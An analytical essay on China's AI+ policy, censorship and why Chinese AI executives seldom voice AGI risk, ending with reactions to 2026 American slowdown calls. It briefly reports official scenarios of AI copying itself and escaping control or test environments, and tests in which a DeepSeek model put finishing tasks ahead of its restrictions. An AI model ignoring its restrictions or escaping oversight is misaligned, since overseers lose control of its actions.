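AI+ began as little more than a slogan. Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) traces it to the 2024 Central Economic Work Conference, the yearly meeting where China's leaders set economic policy, and describes it as a spin-off of the earlier Internet+ campaign. In July 2025 they compared it to a "policy meme", a rallying cry that helped officials and companies raise resources without telling any ministry what to do. The State Council, China's cabinet, gave more detail that August in a document addressed to every province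 and ministry. In March 2026 the government included AI+ in its 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. It also promised to encourage large-scale commercial use of AI, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

### Six fields and no mention of AGI

The State Council (2025) wants people to use AI in six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. It wants AI to help breed crops, match supply with demand in factories, teach children, assist doctors with diagnosis and handle bids for public contracts. It also encourages companies to build apps that offer companionship.

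Eight further items cover what these uses depend on, including models, data, computing power and skilled people. The item on models supports basic research and new model designs, so the State Council isn't asking companies to stop improving their models. But the document never uses the term AGI.

Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that the AI+ document doesn't mention AGI or chips, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. He said the government understands the importance of both but puts more emphasis on spreading AI until it creates value in production and daily life. He was right about AGI but wrong about chips. The State Council asked for breakthroughs in AI chips and in very large computing clusters, which companies use to train powerful models,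 so the government cares more about frontier AI than Gong's summary suggests.

AGI did appear in the five-year plan seven months later, in a promise to "explore development paths" for it. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. However, Chinese officials usually use the term to mean general-purpose AI, and Xinhua's report places it after a list of technologies that includes agents and robots. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that the plan still favours broad deployment over an exclusive focus on frontier research.

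### Seventy per cent of what?

In the best-known part of the document, the State Council calls for the "penetration rate" of applications such as new-generation smart terminals and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The document's examples of smart terminals include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home products and wearables. The Chinese original gives one combined figure for terminals and agents, and the word *deng* ("and so on") leaves the list open. The State Council did not say whether the rate is a share of people, households, companies or devices, or how officials should measure it.

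Descriptions of the target differ partly for this reason. Digital Watch's *China’s AI+ Economy* (2026), a summary of the Davos panel, describes the target as "70% AI agent adoption" and omits devices. SESEC, a European standards office, refers to the adoption of "next-generation AI applications such as intelligent terminals and agents", which is closer to the Chinese wording.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 720 own a phone with AI functions, and 150 of those also use an agent. The town's adoption rate is 72 per cent if officials count everyone who has either, but 15 per cent if they count only people who use agents. On the first count, China could come close to its target simply because people replace their old phones, even if companies build few useful applications.

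Some local governments have set faster targets. The table compares the national targets with those in Chongqing's AI+ plan of December 2025 and the municipal government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026).

| Year | National target | Chongqing's target |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | none | over 70% |
| 2027 | over 70% | over 80% |
| 2030 | over 90% | over 90% |

Chongqing also wants its core AI industry to be worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, has set a target of 100 billion yuan by 2027. In *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School explains that local officials care so much about such numbers because their careers depend on measurable indicators, and that some manipulate the data. Officials can count generously when nobody has defined an indicator, but they still need local companies to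 deploy something they can count.

### Which dangers the document covers

The State Council identifies risks from "black-box" models, whose workings people cannot inspect, from hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and from algorithmic bias. It asks for forward-looking assessment, monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. It also wants officials to assess the risk to employment and steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. The section on international cooperation calls for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but the State Council does not mention loss of control or human extinction, although other official documents discuss loss of control.

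Some Chinese scholars argue that the "addition" of new capabilities also needs the "subtraction" of unsafe practices and ungoverned experiments, according to Singer and Sheehan.

An executive who used the document as a guide to which dangers to discuss in public would talk about errors, bias and jobs. Several have raised similar risks. Robin Li conceded that AI would reduce employment in the near term, and Zhipu warned investors about biased applications. But companies meet these problems in their ordinary business, so these statements don't show that executives were following the State Council.

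### How it reaches companies

The government is itself a customer for AI. The State Council told officials to support AI through public budgets and procurement, and to bring it into city services and government offices. State-owned companies and local governments had already rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025, despite billions of dollars of debt. Singer and Sheehan attribute the rush partly to provincial officials who wanted to attract investment and appear competent.

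Ministries then wrote plans for particular industries. Eight central bodies, including the industry ministry (MIIT), the internet regulator and the commission that supervises state-owned companies, wrote the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). They plan to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET also summarises a plan for energy companies that covers predicting equipment failures and replacing people in dangerous jobs in coal mines and on oil rigs.

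The government also helps with finance and computing power. The State Council wants more "patient capital", meaning investors who will wait years for a return, and ways to share risk and help investors sell their stakes. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of expert comments, Paul Triolo writes that some Chinese banks aim to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30 per cent. He adds that the five-year plan supports government purchases of computing services and aims to lower computing costs for small companies. The State Council also plans national bases where companies can test applications, and wants rules that tolerate failed experiments.

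Officials have told coal mines to adopt tools such as inspection software. A start-up that makes this software may be able to rent cheap computing power, and a bank may be under pressure to lend to it, so its founder can hardly separate her commercial interest from the government's policy.

Company heads also gain access to political leaders. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Communist Party invited leading AI figures to high-level meetings. Singer and Sheehan note that such attention can bring state funding and a chance to influence policymakers directly.

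### Moonshot's two audiences

Moonshot shows how a company's language can change when discussing AI+. Its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, argued against giving up on AGI at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Eleven days later, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, joined Gong on the Davos panel about AI+. The moderator, from the state broadcaster CGTN, asked her what she thought of an approach that focuses on diffusion and does not mention AGI.

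Zhang did not mention it either. She praised China's huge manufacturing and retail industries and its people's openness to new technology. As an example of AI's usefulness, she said job applicants who cannot code now apply to Moonshot with websites they built using AI instead of PDFs. Later she said that Moonshot had built models comparable to the best with 1 per cent of the resources, and presented its research as a search for efficiency.

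Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, went further on the same panel. He said people tend to imagine "one big supersystem" and call it AGI, but that many kinds of models actually serve different purposes. This view suits both the government's approach and Tencent, which sells tools that work with many companies' models.

The contrast between Yang and Zhang shows that Moonshot can discuss its work without mentioning AGI when officials' priorities set the topic, but it does not show that the company changed its goal. The two have different jobs, and the Davos panel was about AI+, so Zhang may simply have answered the question.

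The day after the State Council published the AI+ initiative, China Daily's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) reported that executives and experts expected it to create "new growth drivers" and "high-quality economic development". These are standard official phrases in a state newspaper's paraphrase, so the executives may have used different words.

AI+ evidently did not stop company heads from making grand claims about the future. Eddie Wu of Alibaba gave his speech on superintelligence less than a month after the State Council published its AI+ document, and Zhipu featured AGI prominently in its prospectus that winter.

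### Growth, control and doubt

The government hasn't always favoured technology companies this strongly. Singer and Sheehan divide its AI policy since 2017 into four periods:

- **2017 to early 2020.** Officials set ambitious goals and regulated little. Chinese AI start-ups' share of the world's equity funding rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017.
- **2020 to late 2022.** With the economy strong and Chinese companies leading in facial recognition, officials felt able to tighten control. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the taxi company Didi, and the CAC became the main regulator.
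- **Late 2022 to early 2025.** ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, and economic growth in 2022 was only 3.1 per cent. Regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI, and the state's economic planners gained influence over AI policy.
- **Since early 2025.** DeepSeek has restored leaders' confidence, which would normally lead to tighter control, but the economy remains weak, which argues for growth.

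AI+ belongs mainly to the growth side of this cycle. The State Council put the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body, in charge of coordinating it. An executive can therefore praise applications relatively safely while the economy is weak. Warnings of catastrophe fit neither side as easily, because they might seem to discourage adoption in a growth period and might invite regulation in a control period. This is only an inference from the cycle, and Singer and Sheehan do not test it against what executives say.

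Many people in China doubt that the drive for applications will pay off. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu 2025), an article for the American Jamestown Foundation, collects their objections. Researchers at Tencent's own institute argue that much of the economic growth linked to AI comes from investment rather than higher productivity. Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, compares AI to the Solow paradox, in which companies invest heavily in a technology without making the economy as a whole more productive. Sun Weimin, the chief engineer of the CAC, said that large models were still far from true production tools.

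Others object to waste. Pan Helin, who advises the industry ministry, warned that local governments' blind support for new industries could lead to overcapacity, as happened with solar panels and electric cars. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium writes in DigiChina's collection that local officials raced to build data centres to meet their targets, often without considering whether anyone needed them. Xi shares some of this concern. In July 2025 he complained to a conference on cities that local projects were always "the same few things", including AI and computing power, and asked whether every province should be developing them.

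These critics mostly fear that AI will achieve too little, rather than that it will become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. But their criticism shows that well-placed people in China can question the AI boom in public, at least on economic grounds. Li's warning about a bubble and his complaint that AI does not help most companies earn more are criticisms of this accepted kind, so he needed little courage to make them.

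### Which came first, the policy or the culture?

In DigiChina's collection, the writer Johanna Costigan argues that officials "have given companies the cues for what to focus on". She contrasts this with the United States, where AI companies largely set the terms of the debate about AGI. If she is right, business culture and political pressure are not independent explanations for executives' silence about catastrophe.

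Suppose a chief executive talks only about hospitals because they are his customers, and they buy his product because the government told them to adopt AI. His commercial reason for talking about hospitals then results from policy, so counting him only as evidence for business culture would understate the role of politics.

The application-first culture is older than AI+. In November 2023, Li was already asking for "AI-native" applications and government help with demand. The State Council's document of August 2025 also calls for "AI-native" products and companies. The council may not have taken the idea from Li, but he wanted such a policy well before it existed. GMT8 Press' *Opinions on Further Implementing the "Artificial Intelligence +" Action Release Positive Policy Signals* (2025) reports that an official of the planning commission said the measures responded to problems raised by businesses.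 Officials like to present their policies as helpful, so this is weak evidence on its own. Singer and Sheehan give a firmer example from 2023, when Baidu and other large companies quietly lobbied for softer rules on generative AI and the final rules were less strict.

Chinese companies had already learned to win users quickly with practical products in the mobile internet industry of the 2010s. Mobile payments and online shopping spread through the country and earned clear revenue, which many AI applications have yet to do. Companies developed their own habits of fierce competition, but the state also helped to build the industry. Bequelin describes how the authorities blocked foreign platforms or made them obey the censors, and encouraged Chinese companies to create their own versions, which then faced no established rivals. In DigiChina's collection, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang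 adds that tolerant regulation was central to the industry's early growth.

The state can shape business culture without intimidating executives, for example by paying companies to build applications. Their leaders may then talk about applications simply because those bring in money. If this explained most of the silence about AGI risk, founders who depend less on Chinese state customers should speak more freely about catastrophe. MiniMax sells chatbots and videos mainly to consumers, yet its founder, Yan Junjie, has been no more outspoken than the others. The rewards of AI+ are therefore probably not the main cause, although one company is weak evidence.

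A comparison with the United States also suggests that the programme alone doesn't explain why Chinese executives say little about AGI risk. Martin Chorzempa, writing in the same collection, finds striking similarities between the five-year plan and the American government's AI Action Plan, since both aim to speed up the development and spread of AI. Yet American executives warn of catastrophe. Chorzempa thinks the two countries differ most in the role of the state, which intervenes far more in China. According to Bequelin, companies there depend on officials for licences, credit and clear rules.

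## How far can censorship and political caution explain the silence?

Chinese executives depend on officials, so they have reason to fear them as well as to please them. That fear could keep executives quiet about AGI risk. The state might ban the subject for everyone. Even without a ban, executives might avoid it because they cannot predict how officials would react, while people with less to lose raise it. Or officials might tolerate talk of the danger but not of certain remedies, such as slowing down Chinese AI. Speakers would then describe frightening risks but recommend only what the government already accepts.

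### Punishment and deletion

Alibaba's Jack Ma is the best-known cautionary example for outspoken Chinese executives. On 24 October 2020 he told a financial conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks behaved like pawnshops, because they lent only against collateral, and that regulators were stifling innovation. His financial company, Ant, was days away from raising at least $34 billion in what would have been the world's largest stock market listing. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. Ma then stayed out of public view for nearly three months.

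Ma attacked a policy, and an executive can warn about AI without doing that. Regulators were also tightening their rules for online lenders at the time, so they might have stopped the listing even if he had kept quiet. But no law had forbidden the speech, so other executives had to guess which part of it went too far, and people who don't know what is forbidden usually avoid more than they need to. This caution seems to have faded, at least for optimistic talk. Afra Wang thinks it kept big companies from promoting grand visions for years, but by 2025 Eddie Wu was praising superintelligence.

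The state has also acted against some talk of AI's dangers. *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that censors deleted posts about self-driving crashes, and that state media compared taxi drivers worried about their jobs to the Luddites, English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. None of the deletions it describes involved catastrophic risk. Crash victims and taxi drivers have grievances and could protest together. Superintelligence has not yet harmed anyone, so a post about extinction gives a censor much less to worry about.

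### What editors leave out

Censors do not seem to have blocked American essays about AI catastrophe, which would be an obvious target if they wanted to keep the idea from Chinese readers. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) collected 61 mainland Chinese pieces about four such essays, including the "AI 2027" forecast and "The Adolescence of Technology" by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. All four essays predict superintelligent AI within a few years. Duff found that people in mainland China could read the originals freely, and that 85 per cent of the Chinese pieces reported them without taking sides. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered two of the essays. Duff estimates that coverage of AI 2027 and Amodei's essay probably reached more than a million readers.

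Editors mostly cut the passages about China. Only 43 per cent of the pieces mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news service, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". So editors who were cutting for political safety chose to keep the warnings about AI.

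Duff thinks individual writers and editors made these cuts without state instructions, since the originals were available and some pieces discussed China openly. He cites an earlier study of how Chinese media received AI 2027, which also suspected self-censorship. The study warned against reading too much into one prominent article with every reference to China removed, because it was unclear whether the author, an editor, the publisher or an official was responsible.

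Duff's 61 articles could not include any that censors deleted before he searched. His sources also wrote mainly for people who follow technology, and censors may care more about what reaches everyone else. But a general ban on the subject would hardly have left 61 articles online, several of them on major news sites.

### Officials describe the danger

The CAC, which enforces the rules on online content, has also guided the most detailed official accounts of AI escaping control. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the scenario of an AI copying itself and competing with people for control to a safety framework from September 2024. In September 2025 the drafters added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede this, and they made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle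 was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

In the third version, published on 14 September 2026, a standards body working under the CAC's guidance wrote that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. The body added that whether the technology might outrun human control "demands attention and vigilance". The Korea Times quotes the first phrase as "self-accelerating trend", which is vaguer, so the strength of the warning depends partly on the translation. The government also published this version in English, evidently for foreign readers.

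Officials have also written about more immediate forms of the problem. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planners and the industry ministry listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents, and told developers to get better at blocking misbehaving agents and recovering from their actions. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged vigilance about advanced models that break out of their test environments and attack outside systems.

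Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation that MIRI quotes. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Xi had used similar language at a Politburo study session in January, but she reads that as a remark about future technologies in general. The New York Times, reporting in March on what may have been the same session, took him to be talking about AI. Either way, July was the first time he raised the risk of losing control of AI in a public speech.

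Arcesati doubts that China's leaders share Western safety researchers' fear that an AI might pursue goals of its own. Chinese policy has long asked for AI to be "controllable", which can mean politically controlled, secure against hackers or made in China. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech used human control in a broad sense that included preserving people's judgement and power. But she also notes that Xi distinguished between risks "inherent" in AI and secondary ones, which may mean he is concerned about flaws in model design.

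Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noticed that Xi gave safety a prominent place in his remarks, whereas leaders used to mention it near the end. She suggests that Chinese officials used to see the dangers of advanced models as distant, but that as the models approach the frontier, they want to appear as responsible leaders abroad. She leaves open whether this is more than opportunism.

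Kendra Schaefer of Trivium expects stricter tests before release and tighter rules on what companies may publish. If she is right, Xi's speech made loss of control a respectable subject for executives, since anyone could now quote him on it, but it also showed them that officials were deciding what to restrict. A founder who said then that his own model might be dangerous could have invited restrictions on it.

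### What "safety" means to a regulator

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in official use the security of the state usually comes first. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI safety. Some Western experts took this as a sign that the two countries were starting to agree on catastrophic risk. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks they read too much into it. Ten of the signatories contributed to CAC standards, published in March 2025, that spell out what a company must check.

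A company cannot legally launch a model in China without filing it with the CAC and meeting its standards. These standards require developers to guard against 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list, and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that they update every month. A set of sample questions linked to the standards treats support for human rights as a possible threat to state power. When Colville asked three approved models about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two gave no information on any programme and only praised the government's work.

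*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes the same order of priorities at the top of the security services. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in September 2026 on six kinds of AI risk. He started with political security and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. Lee wonders whose control Xi means when he asks for human control over AI.

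Lee argues that Chinese developers usually worry most about breaching the rules on politically sensitive content, which could endanger future business, and that this makes distant catastrophes hard to prioritise. Political rules would then cause silence about AGI risk even if executives were not afraid to discuss it. Staff who have to keep thousands of questions about national unity up to date have less time to ask whether a model could copy itself. This is Lee's judgement, and she gives no figures for how companies divide their effort, but it fits Alvin Graylin's account of laboratories that treat safety as compliance.

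### Scientists who warn

According to the Carnegie Endowment, people working on AI in China significantly changed how they talk about safety in the two years to August 2024. Most of those who now discuss extreme risks in public are scientists. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests how to judge whether they mean what they say in a one-party state. Sensible people there do not voice beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and a prominent person may repeat a message on instruction. But where the leadership has not settled on a view, experts have considerable freedom, so what they choose to say is some indication of what they think.

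The essay also argues that these warnings would be very inefficient as foreign propaganda, because most of those it collects are in Chinese, often from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody publicised abroad. A scientist may still exaggerate his concern to look far-sighted, and the writer suspects this most of people who took up the subject recently and say little of substance about it.

Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has discussed the risks of advanced AI for years. In 2015 he wrote about a machine "superbrain" and said he did not know whether people would meet angels or devils. He co-wrote a paper on the risks of AGI in 2021, and in 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, that asked laboratories to pause work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4.

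Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the robots became as clever as humans, but had "already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that nobody can fully control or explain neural networks, which is a milder claim than it sounds. He has elsewhere warned of "catastrophic consequences" if machines develop a will of their own. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety to improve as fast as capability, which he calls the 45-degree law after the line it would make on a graph. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

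MIRI's collection has blunter statements. Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and the state newspaper Global Times printed his remarks. In March 2024 he told an interviewer that a superintelligence would see people as people see ants. In June 2025 Andrew Yao warned of "existential risks" and said that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Zeng and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, discussed the danger on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026. The collection deliberately picks the most outspoken people in the field, so it doesn't show what a typical Chinese scientist thinks. But their statements are enough to rule out a ban on discussing the danger publicly, because a ban would have stopped the most prominent people first.

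Speaking out has not obviously damaged them either. Zeng, Yao and Xue are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's equivalent of the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, expect the association to face substantial challenges at home. Lee likewise finds that scientists concerned about frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries, so being able to speak does not mean that officials do what they ask.

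### Which remedies they propose

Scientists' recommendations are more uniform than their fears. Huang and Zeng signed the pause letter in 2023 without visible harm to their careers, but a pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would then have mainly held back American companies. In mid-2025 Huang told an interviewer that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and that people should build stronger shields. He did not withdraw his support for the pause, and the Logogram essay describes the two positions as hard to reconcile.

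By December 2026 Chinese companies were close enough to the frontier to have something to lose from a slowdown, and the foreign ministry had dismissed American calls for one as "fearmongering". At a forum in Hong Kong that month, Xue Lan said that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, according to The Free Press Journal. The other speakers agreed that companies already face recursive self-improvement, but Gao Wen and Gong Ke both rejected a slowdown. Gong wanted companies to report accidents, as airlines do, and thought evidence and the market should set the pace.

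It looks as if these people are allowed to discuss the danger freely as long as they do not ask China to slow down. They could also sincerely think that a slowdown is a bad idea, as many Americans do. Gong's comparison with aviation is a real argument, and he could reasonably believe it. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to see what happened to a Chinese scientist of similar standing who publicly asked for a slowdown of Chinese AI in 2026.

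A limit on which remedies people can propose could discourage executives more than scientists from talking about AGI risk. An executive who says his product might kill everyone will be asked why he is still building it. American executives answer by asking governments to regulate or slow the whole industry. A Chinese founder who can't give that answer may prefer to avoid the subject. But the Chinese government welcomes some proposals, including United Nations rules, emergency planning and cooperation with Washington. Zhipu's founders signed statements in 2024 that asked for such measures.

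### What a founder stands to lose

The state pays professors partly to advise on new technology, so a professor who warns about AI is doing his job. Fu finds that the party leadership increasingly takes account of experts who criticise the AI boom. A professor speaks to officials and other scientists, who expect him to think about the distant future. A chief executive speaks to customers and shareholders as well as regulators, and any of them may take a warning as an admission about his own product.

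A company also has more to lose than a university, whose professors have no models waiting for approval. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. Suppose a founder thinks a public warning has a 1 per cent chance of annoying officials enough to delay his next model by three months, at a cost of 600 million yuan. On average the warning costs him 6 million yuan, and it earns him nothing. These figures are invented, but they show why an executive who considers punishment very unlikely may still keep quiet.

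If this reasoning is right, company heads who profit from talking about danger should do so even under the same regulator, and some do. Li Xiaojian, who runs the safety company Fangcun AI, gave the state newspaper Global Times an interview about his firm's tests of DeepSeek's latest model, which sometimes put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it. In the same article, *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, the firm's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, said that AI may help to develop the next generation of AI, and that supervision may then have to cover the development process itself. Zhang Bo is in a similar position as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems.

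Li Xiaojian was careful, though, to say that the tests did not mean his company had found problems specific to DeepSeek, and that he wanted to highlight challenges common to all large models. He may simply have been polite to a possible client, or reluctant to embarrass a national champion. Neither he nor Dong spoke of mass death or a permanent loss of control. Their interview shows that a Chinese company head can discuss dangerous AI in state media when his business is safety, which suggests that commercial interest affects who speaks up even where politics allows it.

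### Abroad and in private

Neither Robin Li in Paris nor the Moonshot and Tencent executives at Davos raised the possibility of catastrophe, though executives who are afraid of officials at home should be franker abroad.

This is weaker evidence against political caution than it seems, because officials in Beijing can read what executives say abroad. In the invented example at the start, an executive silenced by political caution had a 40 per cent chance of speaking more openly abroad, and finding no difference reduced the probability of caution from 33 to 25 per cent. If he expects officials to read his interview the next morning, that chance may be only 15 per cent. Finding no difference would then reduce the probability of caution only to 32 per cent.

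Private remarks are better evidence, and the best available are the leaked ones that Liang Wenfeng made to investors in May 2026. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he admitted DeepSeek relies on chips from the American company Nvidia and that China is behind the United States. He was not choosing only the safest subjects, yet according to ChinaTalk the dangers of AGI never came up. That counts against political caution as the reason for his silence, but it does not rule out commercial motives, because he was asking for money at the time.

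DeepSeek suspended its second funding round after posts about the remarks went viral in July, according to Stanciuc. This may have made other founders more careful. The company was close to completing a large round by October, so the leak did no lasting damage, but it showed that even a closed investor meeting can become public.

Employees sometimes say more than their bosses. On 14 September Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, wrote on WeChat that humanity has never hesitated to destroy itself. He argued that other companies would carry on even if he resigned or sabotaged a model's training, so he had no choice but to join a brutal arms race. The post had more than 100,000 views within two days, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). It spread mainly because of a passage about Anthropic. NDTV's *Like Hitler Getting Nuclear Bomb* reports that he likened Anthropic reaching AGI first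 to Nazi Germany getting nuclear weapons before the Allies.

The next day Liu wrote that he had not meant to attack Anthropic and that these were only his personal views. An employee of DeepSeek, China's most closely watched AI company, could describe self-destruction to a large audience, at least when the blame fell on an American rival, but he then felt the need to distance himself from his employer. We don't know whether anyone at DeepSeek asked him to.

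If Chinese executives expressed more worry about AGI in private than in public, that alone would not show political fear, because Americans in the industry do the same. Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic that month, wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press to sound sensible, but admit in private that they are afraid. Chinese executives may have the same motive, in a country where warnings of doom are less familiar and officials distrust those that come from foreigners.

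### Caution leaves few traces

Censors can delete only what someone has posted. An executive who turns down an interview or cuts a paragraph from a speech leaves nothing for a researcher to count. The most fearful people will therefore have the fewest posts deleted, so a low number of deletions can mean either that people are free to speak or that they are too afraid to. Asking executives would not help much, since someone who avoids a subject for fear of officials will probably not admit it to a stranger.

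There is slightly more evidence about safety tests than about speeches. According to Lee, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for extreme risks but does not publish the results. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* cites a finding by Concordia, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, that only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported the results of any safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026. Those five suggest that companies are allowed to publish such work. The other five may have been cautious, but they may also have had no results worth publishing or seen no benefit in publishing them, because Chinese law doesn't require companies to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

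Xi's speech in July should have helped to separate caution from the other explanations. The closest any founder is known to have come to a warning that month was Tang Jie's internal memo. But the change in political signals was brief. About eight weeks after the speech, the foreign ministry was calling American warnings fearmongering, and a Chinese founder who sounded like Amodei would have risked appearing to side with the United States. Eight weeks is a short time for executives to drop a habit of several years, so their silence that summer is only weak evidence against political caution as the explanation.

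## How did Chinese companies respond to the American calls for a slowdown in 2026?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI had begun to build better AI and that leading laboratories "must slow the pace" before it outran human control. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him. According to 聯合新聞網, Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American models without permission.

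Chinese companies rarely raise catastrophic risk themselves, but in 2026 reporters asked them about it. The three explanations imply different answers. A company that puts applications first should not much mind a slowdown at the frontier, and might even welcome one, since Robin Li has said that better models can make existing applications obsolete. An executive who fears officials should repeat the government's reply or say nothing, and one who thinks the danger is distant should say so.

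Amodei wrote that his measures, if carried out well, would slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine. No Chinese company head could easily endorse that, whatever he thought of the danger, so the reasons people gave for rejecting the call are better evidence of their views on AGI risk than the rejection itself.

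### The official reply

The state tabloid Global Times responded first, on 13 September, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War script". It accepted that AI brings real dangers, including a crisis of lost control, which it described as a problem for all of humanity. It objected to the measures against China and argued that shutting Chinese companies out would make a loss of control more likely.

The next day, a Reuters reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, about the claim that a Chinese lead in AI could threaten national security. English reports quote him as condemning "fearmongering", which sounds like a dismissal of AI's dangers, but his Chinese words, as 聯合新聞網 gives them, mean roughly "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". He may have been denying that China is dangerous rather than that AI is. An executive who wanted to stay out of trouble could not be sure which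 he meant and had reason to avoid both subjects.

In an editorial the same day, China Daily said American restrictions were spreading from chips to software because the curbs on hardware had failed to stop Chinese companies. It called the three executives' proposal a "coordinated play". The Straits Times quoted the editorial's line that "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." The editorial ended by calling for cooperation with the United States on problems that neither country can manage alone. Also on 14 September, the standards body working under the CAC released its new safety framework, which warns about recursive self-improvement.

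Chinese suspicion of such warnings predated the September calls. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University (2025) argued that countries and companies compete to define AI risk because whoever defines it also shapes the rules. She wrote that American talk of existential risk presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it, though she still wanted technical safeguards and contingency plans. In August 2026 a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV attacked Amodei by name, according to La Opinión's *Cuál es la visión de China sobre los peligros*, a BBC report in Spanish, so any Chinese executive who agreed with him in September would have been contradicting state media.

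The official line left room to say that the danger was real but the American remedy was wrong. Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, took almost exactly that position. World Journal reports that he thought Amodei's call reflected a growing risk from AI and also continued his hostility towards China.

### A pause helps whoever is ahead

Several engineers objected that a slowdown would be unfair. Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team, argued on X that a general pause would be a precaution for the leaders, who already have resources, but would close the frontier to companies still building themselves up before they could compete. He posted this on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, so he must have been responding to earlier American talk of slowing down.

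Lin Junyang, who led the Qwen models before leaving Alibaba, complained on 13 September that just as Chinese developers tried to speed up, Americans were telling them to slow down. Lin told American executives to stop pretending that they needed permission, apparently meaning that they could slow down on their own if they wanted to. The same day, Ronny He, an engineer at MiniMax, asked why the Americans always got to define the game and change its rules, when only yesterday the mission had been AGI. Exame collected these posts.

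Whether a pause protects the leaders depends on who has to stop. Suppose an American laboratory scores 100 on some measure of ability and gains 10 points a year, while a Chinese one scores 85 and gains 15. If neither pauses, they draw level at 130 after three years. If both pause for three years, the Chinese laboratory is still 15 points behind at the end, which is Zhang's complaint. If only the American one pauses, the Chinese one catches up after one year and is 30 points ahead after three.

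Amodei combined the slowdown with export controls to avoid that last outcome. In the same invented example, the American laboratory might agree to gain only 5 points a year while chip shortages held the Chinese one to 4. After three years the gap would grow from 15 points to 18. For a Chinese engineer, this is worse than the general pause that Zhang described, because the Chinese laboratory has no say in it.

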